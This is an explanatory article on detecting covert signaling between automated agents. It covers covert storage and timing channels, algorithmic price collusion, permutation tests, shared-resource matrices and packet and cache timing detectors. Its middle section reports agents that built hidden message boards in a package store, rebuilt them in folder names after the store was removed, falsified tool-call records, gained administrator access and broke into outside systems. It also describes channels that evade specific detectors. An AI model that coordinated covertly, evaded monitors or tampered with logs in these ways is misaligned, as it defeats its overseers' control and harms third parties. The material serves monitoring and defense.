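# Detecting covert signaling channels between automated agents in shared environments

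## What counts as a covert signal between automated agents

Automated agents are programs that act without a person approving each step. They set prices in online shops, trade shares and run jobs on servers. The newest kind, the language-model agent, uses a large language model to choose actions and operate tools such as a browser or a file system. Most agents work in a shared environment, meaning anything that several of them can affect and observe, such as an order book (the running list of offers to buy and sell in a market), a file store, a processor or a web page. One agent can observe what another does there, so information can pass between programs that cannot send each other messages.

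A covert signaling channel passes information through a shared environment in a way that the environment's operator did not intend for communication or cannot readily see. The monitor, a person or program that looks for such channels, works from the trace, which is a record of the agents' actions, messages and tool calls, with their times. The monitor's main difficulty is that agents often behave alike for reasons unrelated to signaling.

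### Lampson's covert channels

The term "covert channel" comes from computer security. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. Through a storage channel, the program could write the data into a file that its owner opens later. Through a "legitimate" channel, it could encode a few bits in the bill for its services. Covert channels are those "not intended for information transfer at all". For example, the program could vary how heavily it loads the machine, so that a second program running at the same time detects the change in speed.

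That definition excluded storage channels, but usage soon widened. By 1983, Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* counted both storage and timing channels as covert. Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* treats this as the normal usage and classifies channels like the bill as "information hiding".

In a storage channel, the sender signals by changing the state of something in the system, such as whether a file exists or a lock is on. Millen first encountered the problem in a meeting where a designer explained that one process could signal to another by using up the disk quota. Millen had just finished a mathematical proof that the same system satisfied its security model. In a timing channel, the sender changes how long the receiver has to wait for something, and the receiver interprets the delay.

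Kemmerer gives minimum conditions for storage channels and timing channels. A storage channel needs an attribute of a shared resource that both programs can reach, a way for the sender to change it, a way for the receiver to detect the change, and some way of starting the exchange and keeping events in order. A timing channel also needs the shared attribute and the ordering, plus a clock and a sender that can affect the receiver's response time. A monitor can use these conditions mainly to rule out channels, since a channel that fails any one of them cannot work.

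Storage and timing channels overlap. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US National Computer Security Center, finds no fundamental theoretical difference between them and keeps the distinction only for consistency with the government's evaluation criteria. The distinction still matters for collecting evidence, because an investigator may find a leftover file days later but can recover a delay only if someone logged the times.

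Lampson pointed out that suitable coding can get information through reliably however small the sender's effect on the system, as long as it is not zero, although the rate may be very low. The idea of forbidden communication carries over less well from this work to marketplaces. The US criteria that Gligor explains define a covert channel as one that transfers information in violation of the system's security policy. A secure operating system has such a policy, but a marketplace usually has no rule against sellers seeing each other's prices, which everyone is supposed to see. A price is therefore closest to Lampson's bill, a legitimate output that may carry extra information, and evidence that one program reacted to another's price does little to show that the two are signaling covertly.

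### Two prices rise on the same morning

Suppose two rival sellers offer the same kettle on a website, and each lets a program set the price. At nine on Tuesday, both programs raise the price from $40 to $46. This could have happened in at least four ways.

One program, or the person running it, may have explicitly proposed $46 in a chat or an email, and the other may have agreed. In that case, the message itself is the evidence. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) rate open collusion as the kind that message monitoring detects best. They also warn that optimizing agents against such a monitor would encourage less visible kinds of collusion.

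The programs may instead have used implicit communication, in which an ordinary action carries the information. Perhaps the first program ended its price in 07 cents the evening before, and the second responds to that ending by moving at nine. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) describes supplier agents in a procurement auction, where the phrasing of bids, their timing or the order of queries could carry the few bits that a bidding ring needs. To detect such a signal, the analyst looks for a detail that has no commercial purpose but predicts the other program's next move, then changes only that detail and checks whether the move changes. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) applies this idea to messages by rewording one without changing its meaning, then comparing how much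 the suspected partner's action changes with how much an uninvolved agent's does.

Tacit collusion means holding prices at non-competitive levels without any agreement or message. It "need involve no communication between the parties" (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003, *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*). Sellers keep prices high because they expect rivals to retaliate if they undercut. Suppose two sellers with equal costs evenly split a total profit of π per period at the high price, and each weights the next period's profit by δ, between 0 and 1, relative to this period's. Keeping the price high is worth π/2 × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π/(2(1 − δ)) to each seller. Undercutting slightly earns the whole π once, then nothing, because a price war follows. The high price therefore survives if δ is at least 1/2. With n sellers the threshold is 1 − 1/n, so a third seller raises it to 2/3.

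*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), reviewing earlier experiments with learning programs, describes the signature of tacit collusion as punishment of a price cut followed by a return to the high price. It also cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins in local two-firm markets rose after both firms adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. A change in costs would not obviously explain that difference.

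The last possibility is a common cause, an outside influence that affects both programs even though nothing passes between them. The US Federal Trade Commission tells consumers that petrol stations that raise prices together could be fixing prices or responding independently to the same market conditions, such as more expensive crude oil. In the kettle example, the analyst would check whether the wholesale price rose on Monday night.

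Rival sellers' agents may run the same language model, a common cause of matching behavior that cost records don't show. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make the same mistakes, more so when they share a developer or base architecture. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), agents answered forecasting questions in separate runs, without contact. Their errors had a correlation of 0.68 when they used the same model and 0.40 when they used different models. Ten agents on one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Two kettle programs built on one model could easily pick the same morning and the same $46 price. The right comparison for them is a pair of copies that cannot observe each other.

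Where the analyst can intervene, the four histories predict different results.

| Explanation | Hide each seller's price from the other program | Randomize price endings and the exact minute of changes | Compare only mornings with the same costs and demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit messages | Joint rises continue while messages flow | Joint rises continue | Joint rises remain |
| Implicit communication through price details | Joint rises stop | Joint rises stop | Joint rises remain |
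| Tacit collusion | High prices erode, since neither program can detect a cut | High prices continue | High prices remain |
| Common cause | Joint rises continue | Joint rises continue | Joint rises mostly disappear, if the records include the cause |

Real cases are harder to classify, particularly between the second and third rows, because a tacitly colluding program also reads its rival's price and reacts to it. The biological distinction between signals and cues helps here. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* (Smit, 2016) defines a signal as behavior that evolved for its effect on a receiver whose response evolved to match. A cue, such as a predator's height, informs the receiver but did not evolve to do so. With "designed or trained" in place of "evolved", a price ending that two programs use as a code is a signal, while a price that a seller sets to make money is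 a cue, even if a rival learns from it.

Some prices are plausibly both real offers to customers and signals to competitors. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* describes "resetting" strategies in online retail, which regularly raise a price to encourage competitors to follow, and finds that competitors do. Randomizing the last two digits of such a price would not remove the signal, because the increase itself is the invitation to follow.

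Papers also use "tacit collusion" to mean different things. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) applies it to coded language about retail prices, which is communication in the ordinary sense. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) applies it to energy companies that follow pricing rules from a common hub, which is closer to coordination through a common cause. The economists' meaning, collusion without communication, is more useful for choosing a test because it identifies cases where there is no message to find.

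### Deception, obstruction and harmless signals

Kemmerer assumed that sender and receiver work together. That assumption fails for two practices in financial markets, spoofing and quote stuffing, because the receiver gains nothing from either. In spoofing, a trader places orders it intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. In quote stuffing, a trader sends and cancels very large numbers of orders in a short time, which can slow or confuse other traders.

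Spoofing and quote stuffing still belong with covert signals, because they also involve one program acting on others through a shared environment, and they leave evidence in the same kind of trace. Smit's scheme can accommodate both. Animals that respond to honest threats can be exploited by a cheat that always threatens, and spoofing exploits traders' reliance on honest orders in much the same way. Quote stuffing is closer to what biologists call coercion, where the act serves to affect the receiver but the receiver's response is not an adaptation to it. Smit's example is a push. The statistical question is also similar in each case, namely whether one program's behavior depends on what another did to the order book.

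Plenty of signaling harms nobody, so detecting a signal is a reason to find out what it was for. Two programs that share a server may each slow down when they detect that the other is busy, and both finish sooner. Kemmerer notes that many storage and timing channels are a necessary part of a system's normal operation. The FTC tells companies that matching a competitor's price may be good business, so long as the decision did not rest on an agreement or coordination with the competitor. Harm can also occur without a hidden signal. Denamganaï states that the rewording test detects a private channel, not collusion as such, and that it misses agents that collude because they share a reward while their messages stay neutral.

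### Null models and the permutation test

To test whether the kettle programs are signaling, the analyst needs a null model, which describes how the trace would look if they were not. A crude null model assumes that each program chooses its mornings at random, while a better one lets both respond to the wholesale price. The choice of null model often matters more than the choice of test statistic, because a test may flag any pattern the null model leaves out, including patterns with an innocent common cause.

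Judging a test requires both its false-positive rate, the share of innocent cases it flags, and its power, the share of real cases it flags. In Denamganaï's simulated markets, a monitor that read every seller's messages flagged 9 of the 10 markets with no collusion, a false-positive rate of 90 percent. Another monitor, which read only one seller's messages, flagged none of the 50 markets, including those with collusion, so its false-positive rate and power were both zero.

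Entropy measures how unpredictable a variable is, in bits. If its values have probabilities p, the entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, and a price that never changes has zero. Entropy also limits how much information an action can convey, so a choice among four equally likely price endings conveys at most two bits.

Mutual information measures how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is defined as I(A;B) = H(B) − H(B|A), where H(B) is the entropy of B and H(B|A) is the entropy that remains once A is known. It is zero only when the two variables are independent, so it reflects any form of dependence. However, it doesn't show which variable influenced the other, and a common cause raises it just as a signal does. Estimates from short records also tend to be above zero even for unrelated programs, so the analyst needs to know how large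 a value chance alone would produce.

A permutation test compares the observed statistic with the values it takes after shuffling the labels or times. The following example uses six mornings of kettle prices, few enough to run the test by hand.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | – | rise | – | rise | – | rise |
| Program B | – | rise | – | rise | – | rise |
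| Wholesale cost | – | up | up | up | – | up |

The statistic is the number of mornings on which both programs raise the price, which is 3. If we ignore the cost row for now, hold A fixed and shuffle B, B's three rises can fall on six mornings in 20 ways. One of these gives 3 matches, nine give 2, nine give 1, and one gives none. If all 20 are equally likely under the null model, the chance of 3 matches is 1 in 20, or 5 percent. Had the programs matched on only two mornings, the chance of at least that many matches would have been 10 in 20, which is too high to count as evidence.

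The cost row shows that all of B's rises fell on the four mornings when the wholesale cost went up, so a fairer null model shuffles them among only those four. That leaves 4 arrangements, one of which gives 3 matches. The chance of 3 matches therefore rises from 1 in 20 to 1 in 4, which means most of the apparent evidence came from the cost.

However, the fairer test has no power with only those four mornings if the analyst flags only results with a chance of 5 percent or less, because no pattern within them could qualify. Eight cost-increase mornings with four rises by each program would be enough, because there are 70 arrangements and complete agreement has a chance of 1 in 70.

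With longer records, the analyst draws a few thousand random shuffles instead of listing every possible one, and has to watch for drift, because a high price today usually means a high price tomorrow. Shuffling single days destroys that pattern in the comparison set, so two unrelated prices that both happen to climb over a month can look linked. Shuffling whole weeks, or sliding one series along the other, preserves more of the pattern.

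## Listing the shared places where agents could signal

The permutation test on the kettle prices was possible because somebody had recorded both prices. An analyst watching a server full of agents has no obvious pair of series to compare. The agents can affect each other through files, queues, quotas and many other shared resources, and logging them all in equal detail is rarely practical. So the analyst first lists what the agents share, then decides which parts to watch. Kemmerer devised the shared resource matrix to do this when analyzing secure computer systems.

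### How the matrix works

Kemmerer's table has a row for each attribute of each shared resource and a column for each operation that a program can perform. Attributes get separate rows because two programs may be able to see different attributes of the same resource. For example, one may be able to find out only whether a file is locked, and the other only its size. The analyst reads the description of each operation and marks R where it references an attribute and M where it modifies one. Conditions count as references, so an operation that changes a file only when the file is unlocked gets an R in the lock's row.

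Some references are indirect. Suppose a login operation reads the password file and updates a list of active users, and a second operation reads that list. The second operation doesn't read the password file itself, but its result may still depend on the file's contents. Kemmerer therefore adds an R for the password file to the second operation's column, and repeats the procedure until no new marks appear.

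Rows that lack either letter then drop out, because a channel needs both a change and a way to detect it. Every remaining combination of an M and an R is a possible channel, and the analyst gives it one of four verdicts:

- The two programs already have a permitted way to communicate, so the channel is of no consequence.
- The receiver learns nothing useful.
- The sender and the receiver are the same program.
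- A potential covert channel exists.

One of the channels in Kemmerer's example system depends on an operation that fails. A program has to lock a file before editing it, and the lock attempt fails if another program has the file open for reading. A program that is only allowed to read the file can therefore pass one bit to a program that is only allowed to write to it, by keeping the file open or closed. A log of successful operations would miss the failed lock attempt from which the receiver learns that the file is open.

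For each potential channel, Kemmerer estimates how many bits per second it could carry, then decides whether to block it, add noise or ignore it. In a real network system, the fastest channel could carry 5,000 bits per second and a typical one 20, though interference from other programs made the practical rates much lower. Even 20 bits per second is a lot for agents that can write, because at eight bits per character they could send a 50-character request in 20 seconds.

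### A matrix for three agents

A language-model agent with a command line can perform far too many operations to list, so for a group of such agents it is easier to use one column per agent instead of one per operation. An M then means that the agent has any way to change the attribute, and an R means that the agent can observe it.

Suppose agent A builds software packages, agent B hands out tasks, and agent C runs tests. They share a package store (a server that programs download software from), a task queue, and a limit of 100 requests per minute to an outside service. The operator wants A to supply packages to B and C, and B to send tasks to A and C. C reports only to a person.

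| Shared attribute | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages in the store | R, M | R | R |
| Download counts | M | R, M | M |
| Text of waiting tasks | R | R, M | R |
| Number of waiting tasks | R, M | R, M | R, M |
| Requests left this minute | R, M | R, M | R, M |
| Version of the store's software | R | R | R |

Only A can change the packages, and B and C can observe them, so the first row has two possible channels. The download counts also have two, because every agent's downloads raise them but only B can see them. The task text has two more, from B to each of the others. All three agents can change and observe the number of waiting tasks and the remaining requests, so each of those rows has six. None of the agents can change the store's software version, so that row has none, and the total is 18.

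Now suppose B looks at the download counts when it decides which tests to assign. A and C read the resulting tasks, so each gets an indirect R for the download counts. This adds four possible channels, for a total of 22.

Kemmerer's first verdict would dismiss 16 of them, because the operator already lets A and B communicate with each other and with C. The remaining six all run from C, three to A and three to B. Dismissing the 16 makes sense if the aim is to keep secrets from reaching the wrong program, since a program that may already send messages leaks nothing extra through a side route. It makes less sense if the aim is to learn what the agents are arranging, because A and B could discuss routine work in the task text, which staff review, and settle something else through the number of tasks. Deleting those 16 channels would be a mistake, though they can have a lower priority.

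The matrix also shows where a repair would help most. If the operator gave each agent its own request allowance, all six channels in that row would disappear.

Sources disagree about how far the method covers timing. *Detecting Covert Channels*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas, limits it to storage channels. Kemmerer used it to find a timing channel, but only after adding a row for the system clock and an operation for giving up the processor early, and still had to work out separately how a delay could carry a message. The matrix can record that two agents share a processor, but an analyst has to measure the delays to find hardware timing channels.

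### The package store at OpenAI

In 2026, agents at OpenAI used a package store as a message board, first in training runs and later in ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity test tasks. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents in those tests from one another. In July, some of the agents in those tests broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's August technical report gives an unusually complete record of how staff noticed the message board.

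| Date in 2026 | Agents' activity | What staff or monitoring tools noticed |
|---|---|---|
| April 20 | First known file that agents wrote to the store | |
| May 12 | An agent leaves a note asking for a file that its task needs | |
| May 13 | Other agents find such notes, and a board develops | |
| Around May 26 | The board is in use | An internal team sees an agent using it |
| June 27 | An agent sweeps network ports | An alert leads responders to the board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
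| July 4–5 | Heavy activity makes the store unavailable | An alert leads responders to a compromise of the store, which they take offline |
| July 8 | Agents start a new board in the rebuilt store | |
| July 19 | Agents use the store's accounts in unusual ways | An alert starts the investigation that connects the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

The analyst should fill in the matrix by trying the operations or reading the logs. A matrix based on the store's purpose would have revealed nothing, because agents that only download packages would have an R in every column and no M. The credential that OpenAI gave the agents also let them write files, so they could post notes without exploiting a security flaw. Kemmerer similarly warns that a matrix drawn from a plain-English description cannot uncover every channel. At OpenAI, the first known write came 22 days before the first note. An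 alert for any write to a supposedly read-only resource could have exposed the error without anyone recognizing a message.

The incident also suggests that agents may not need a prior arrangement to meet one of Kemmerer's conditions for a channel, that sender and receiver have some way to start the exchange and keep events in order. The agent that left the May 12 note had made no arrangement with a reader. It guessed that another agent might have the file, and a note in a store can stay there until somebody finds it. Agents with similar training and similar blocked tasks are also likely to search the same places. The analyst should assume that agents can meet this condition wherever data persists.

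All three formal alerts came from side effects. A port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which respond, triggered the first. The second followed the outage, and the third came from unusual account activity. None of the tools that raised them tested whether the agents were communicating.

Such a test might have led to an earlier discovery, but it would not have been enough. An internal team saw board activity in May, and the responders to the June 27 alert identified the store as an improvised message board. OpenAI nevertheless states that in early July the board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders" responsible for incident response. The responders knew what the store was 22 days before the July 19 alert, but this didn't lead anyone to treat communication between agents as an incident in itself. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party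 impact from misaligned models* that it initially understood the case primarily as a security issue. It now plans to make unauthorized coordination between agents a trigger for escalation.

OpenAI also says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is plausible because the agents often discussed the board openly in their reasoning. But the company made this estimate after studying the case closely, so it is weaker evidence than a result on an incident the monitor's designers had not seen.

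The July repair shows why the matrix needs regular updates. OpenAI took the store offline, removed the shared credential from new workloads and brought a rebuilt store online on July 6. Less than three days later the agents had a new board, with messages in folder names instead of file contents. A scan of file contents would have missed these messages. Folder names are a separate attribute and have their own row in the matrix.

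Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, measured how much agents used the new board. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that roughly 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. More than 50 agents had joined within a few hours of the first message. These figures exclude the earlier board and some smaller ones that agents used in the same week. OpenAI estimates the main board held at least 95 percent of the unauthorized communication through the store in that period.

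The messages and files took up about 1.2 million entries, because agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The same part of the store held another 18.8 million entries, and on a first inspection fewer than 5 percent of those looked like ordinary package use. Even a crude comparison of the store's contents with normal downloads should have flagged the abnormal entries, but it would not have identified a message board, because most of them came from other attempts to cheat on the tasks.

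A monitor that tracks only the overall rate of unauthorized communication can also miss a rise in serious cases. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model in the incident, the overall rate was fairly steady, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

Task difficulty is a better clue to where to look. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved were 22 percent of the 898 tasks, but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the board. However, being blocked on the same task can also make agents act alike without communicating. For example, two agents that need the same missing file may search the same store in the same way. To distinguish this from communication, the analyst needs to know which agent read what, and when.

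### What to log for later tests

Many of OpenAI's workloads used the same credential for the store. A log that identifies users by credential would show a single account leaving a note and later reading it. In the matrix, all the agents' columns merge into one, and every exchange between them looks like Kemmerer's harmless case of a program sending information to itself. A permutation test also fails, because it needs separate series for A and B. Each agent run therefore needs its own credential. The log should also record the run's model and task, so that the analyst can compare agents that had the same reasons to behave alike.

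Names inside the messages don't reliably identify who wrote them, because the agents chose their own names and nothing in an unsigned message proves its author. The agents seem to have considered this a problem too. By the end of July 13, some had published cryptographic keys under 19 names and signed about 430 messages with them.

Wijk and colleagues had to work out which agent wrote each message from about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). In a random sample of 100 messages, AI agents working for the investigators found the exact action that wrote 93 and a probable author for nearly all the rest. The whole investigation used roughly $400,000 of computing credits. If each agent had had its own credentials, finding a message's author would have been a simple lookup.

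The transcripts also had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions, so the investigators estimated those from moments when an agent saw the current time. They checked the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting each from neighboring ones. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours. Stretches of transcript with many known times were overrepresented in this check, so typical errors elsewhere may be larger.

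Twelve-second accuracy is enough to show how a board grew over several days, but too coarse to test whether one agent reacts within a second of another or whether the length of a pause carries a message. Clocks that disagree can also make events appear out of order. If A's clock runs two seconds fast and B replies after one second, the log shows the reply before the message. The simplest remedy is to have the shared service timestamp every action with its own clock, in addition to the time each agent's machine records.

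The log also has to include reads. A record of writes covers only the M half of the matrix, so a note that nobody opened looks the same as one that 50 agents acted on. The copy of the board that OpenAI gave the investigators contained the messages, but they needed the transcripts to see who had read them and what those readers did next. Logging reads also helps with statistical analysis. If B changes its behavior after A posts a note, the analyst can compare B with similar agents that never opened the note.

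The log should include failed actions because a failure can carry information, as in Kemmerer's locked file, and because the shared place may keep no record of the attempt. When Wijk and colleagues rebuilt the board's traffic from the transcripts, they got about 110,000 apparently distinct messages, far more than the board held. They attribute some of the excess to duplicates and probably more of it to posts that failed, for example because they were too long. The board contained no trace of those failed posts. Cancelled actions should be logged too. In an order book, for example, an investigator needs the cancelled orders to detect spoofing, and a log of only completed trades would omit them.

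A monitor should not depend on a single copy of the record. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some recorded tool calls in about 7 percent of the transcripts, apparently as small tests. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different copies of the data. Interruptions also removed an estimated 3 to 4 percent of the agents' activity after they had found the board.

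A second log, kept by the shared service, lets the analyst check each transcript against what the service received. This log also needs protection. Agents had gained administrator access to the store before OpenAI copied the board on July 20. Wijk and colleagues saw no successful deletions but could not rule them out. The service should therefore immediately send each new log entry to a separate machine that the agents cannot reach.

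## Testing timing and resource use for hidden messages

From a log with reliable timestamps, an analyst can measure the delay between each action and the next. If an agent is using a timing channel, its message is encoded in those delays, and the analyst has to find signs of it without knowing the code. Security researchers have mostly studied this problem with packets, the small units in which networks carry data. They compare a suspect stream of packets with ordinary traffic and look for delays that are too regular, have an unusual mix of lengths or come in an unusual order.

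### Delays that are too regular

Cabuk, Brodley and Shields (2004), in *IP Covert Timing Channels*, tested their detectors on a simple channel. The sender divides time into equal intervals and, in each one, sends a packet for 1 or stays silent for 0. The delays between packets therefore cluster around multiples of the interval, whereas ordinary packets can arrive at any time.

Their regularity test splits the record into windows of equal size and calculates the standard deviation σ of the delays in each window. It then compares every pair of windows:

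regularity = standard deviation of |σᵢ − σⱼ| / σᵢ, over all pairs with i < j

A low score means that the delays vary by about the same amount throughout the record. In records of 2,000 packets with windows of 100, the channel's score averaged 4.63, compared with 34.32 for web traffic and 16.46 for file transfers. But two innocent samples, one file transfer and one stream of UDP packets (a format common in live audio and video), scored about as low as the channel, because programs that send such traffic often send packets as fast as they can, which keeps the delays regular.

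The test caught the simple channel every time and raised no false alarms. It failed when the channel varied its interval or mixed in ordinary traffic. The false-alarm result comes from only 20 test records, ten for each of two kinds of traffic. A test that wrongly flags one innocent record in ten would still have a 12 percent chance of flagging none of the 20.

A second measure, ε-similarity, was harder to defeat. It sorts the delays by length and finds the share of neighboring delays that differ by less than a fraction ε. With ε at 0.005, the share was about 40 percent for the channel and 11 percent for web traffic. At most thresholds, a majority vote across seven values of ε still detected the channel when the interval varied, and it wrongly flagged 10 percent of innocent records. When ordinary traffic made up half the record, the test missed at least 86 percent of the covert cases.

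Cabuk and colleagues also measured synthetic "normal" traffic and found it far more regular than real traffic. A baseline made by simulating innocent agents could also be too regular.

### The mix of delay lengths

Gianvecchio and Wang (2011), in *An Entropy-Based Approach to Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, compared four tests on four channels:

- A fixed-interval channel like the one above, which switched among three intervals.
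- A replay channel, which reuses delays recorded from ordinary traffic, in an order that depends on the message.
- A modeled channel, which draws its delays from a statistical model of ordinary traffic.
- JitterBug, a keyboard device that slightly delays what a person types.

The experiment used 100 records of 2,000 packets for each kind of traffic, and each test's cutoff was set to flag 1 percent of innocent training records. On new innocent traffic, the false-positive rates were between 0 and 3 percent. The table gives the share of covert records each test caught.

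| Test | Fixed interval | Replay | Modeled | JitterBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularity | 54% | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 100% | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| Entropy | 100% | 2% | 55% | 100% |
| Corrected conditional entropy | 100% | 100% | 95% | 4% |

The regularity test did much worse here than in the 2004 experiment, mainly because ordinary web traffic varied so much. That traffic's scores averaged 35.7 with a standard deviation of 36.6, so a cutoff low enough to flag only 1 percent of ordinary records missed nearly half of the fixed-interval ones.

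The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the whole distribution of delays with a reference. If S₁(x) and S₂(x) are the shares of delays no longer than x in the sample and the reference, the statistic is the largest gap between them, max |S₁(x) − S₂(x)|. Innocent web records averaged 0.18, the cutoff was 0.36, and the fixed-interval channel averaged 0.71. The replay channel also averaged 0.18, because it uses the same delays as innocent traffic. The test also misses JitterBug, which adds at most 20 milliseconds to a delay. This shifts the distribution slightly in many places, so the largest gap stays small.

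The entropy test can detect these small shifts. Gianvecchio and Wang divided the range of possible delays into 65,536 bins, sized so that ordinary traffic would fall into each equally often. Ordinary delays spread widely across the bins and have high entropy, while delays that pile up in unusual places have less. The maximum entropy for a record of 2,000 delays is log₂ 2,000, or about 10.97 bits, reached when no two delays share a bin. Ordinary SSH traffic (remote command-line sessions) averaged 10.66 bits, and JitterBug lowered this to 8.20. The modeled channel's delays were slightly too evenly spread, with an entropy of 10.74 bits compared with 10.45 for ordinary web traffic.

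### The order of delays

None of the first three tests could reliably catch the replay channel, whose only abnormality is the order of its delays. Conditional entropy measures how unpredictable the next delay is once the previous ones are known. Consider two agents that each produce nine delays, in seconds:

| Delay | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
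| Agent A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Agents A and B both have five short delays and four long ones, with a mean of 1.9 seconds, so any test of the distribution gives them the same score. But A's delays come in runs. Its next delay is the same as the last one in three cases out of four, so the conditional entropy is −¾ log₂ ¾ − ¼ log₂ ¼ = 0.81 bits. B's next delay is the same in four of eight cases, split evenly between short and long, so its conditional entropy is 1 bit. Ordinary network traffic tends to resemble A because it comes in bursts. A covert channel that sets the order of its delays from the bits of a message breaks up the bursts, so its traffic resembles B.

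Looking further back would reveal longer patterns, but it needs much more data. Every run of three delays that B's record continues occurs only once, so the next delay looks perfectly predictable and the conditional entropy falls to zero. The corrected version adds a penalty for this:

CCE = H(Xₘ | X₁, …, Xₘ₋₁) + (share of patterns of length m that occur once) × H(X₁)

The score is the lowest value over all pattern lengths m. With three previous delays, B's penalty is the full entropy of a single delay, 0.99 bits. The corrected score is 0.99 for both agents because nine delays are too few to show that A's runs are more than chance.

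With 2,000 delays and five bins, innocent web traffic averaged 1.96 bits out of a possible log₂ 5, or 2.32. The replay channel averaged 2.22, and its scores did not overlap with those of innocent traffic. The modeled channel averaged 1.16, which is too predictable, because it updated its model every 100 packets and so short delays followed short delays more often than in real traffic. The test misses JitterBug because the bins are so wide that a few extra milliseconds rarely move a delay into a different one.

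The two entropy tests together caught all four channels, but the table makes them look slightly better than they would be in practice. Gianvecchio and Wang chose the cutoff's direction for each channel, flagging high conditional entropy for the replay channel and low for the modeled one. An analyst who doesn't know which channel to expect has to flag both extremes on both tests. Adding up the false-positive rates of these checks for web traffic gives as much as 3 percent instead of 1.

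Shorter records also make the tests less likely to detect a channel. The corrected test needed about 700 delays to detect the replay channel reliably. The entropy test needed at least 1,600 for JitterBug, which is more than half an hour of typing at the average delay of 1.27 seconds. Detecting the modeled channel took close to 2,000 delays.

Gianvecchio and Wang accept that a covert channel could in theory be undetectable if each delay in ordinary traffic is independent of the ones before it, because a message would then have no order to disturb. Their method relies on ordinary traffic having a complicated structure that is hard to imitate.

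### Competition for shared hardware

Programs on the same computer can also affect each other's speed by competing for parts of the processor. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents in separate virtual machines had exchanged test secrets through shared hardware, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *AI-ágensek rejtett csatornákon kommunikáltak* (2026). Network logs don't record such an exchange, so detectors have to examine how programs compete for the hardware.

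*CC-Hunter* (Chen and Venkataramani, 2014) relies on the fact that a sender has to cause enough conflicts for the receiver to notice a delay. For the memory bus, which carries data between processor and memory, the detector counts conflicts in 40-microsecond windows and plots how many windows had each number of conflicts. With ordinary programs, nearly all windows have few or no conflicts. The covert channel added a second peak at around 20 conflicts.

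The detector's score is the share of windows that fall in the second hump, counting only windows with at least one conflict. Covert channels scored at least 0.9 and ordinary programs scored below 0.5, so Chen and Venkataramani set the threshold at 0.5. The detector also checks whether similar bursts recur over a period of up to 51 seconds, because many programs have occasional bursts.

The cache, a small fast memory for recently used data, needs a different test. There the sender and receiver take turns displacing each other's data, so the detector records who displaced whom and looks for oscillation. It calculates the autocorrelation, which measures how well a series matches a copy of itself shifted by p steps:

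rₚ = Σ (Xᵢ − X̄)(Xᵢ₊ₚ − X̄) / Σ (Xᵢ − X̄)²

A channel that used 512 groups of cache slots produced a peak of 0.89 at a shift of 533 steps. The shift exceeded 512 because other programs interfered.

CC-Hunter detected channels that carried between 0.1 and 1,000 bits per second. The slowest cache channel showed only weak oscillation over the usual window of a tenth of a second, but clear peaks in shorter windows. CC-Hunter raised no false alarms on 128 pairs of ordinary programs, which Chen and Venkataramani had paired to make conflicts likely. One pair of mail servers produced a second hump, but its score stayed below 0.5. Zero alarms in 128 trials is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 2 percent. The method relies on repeated conflicts, so it cannot detect a secret that leaks in a single pass.

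*Cyclone* (Harris, Wei and colleagues, 2019) looks for cyclic interference between programs, a more specific pattern than heavy competition. To get information through the cache, program A puts it into a known state, program B changes that state, and A checks for the change. Interference therefore runs from A to B and back to A. If a third program displaces the data in between, the cycle breaks and A gets no information about B. Ordinary programs displace each other's data constantly but complete such cycles much less often.

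Cyclone labels each slot in the cache with its current and previous users and counts completed cycles in short intervals. When a count exceeds a threshold based on innocent programs, a classifier trained only on innocent behavior determines whether to raise an alarm. Harris and colleagues used mixes of four ordinary programs to compare Cyclone with two detectors that count one-way displacement. The simpler detector raised 300,000 false alarms per second, about one for every interval. A version that counted separately for different parts of the cache raised 12,000, and Cyclone raised 12. Neither comparison detector used CC-Hunter's oscillation test, so these results don't show that CC-Hunter would raise thousands.

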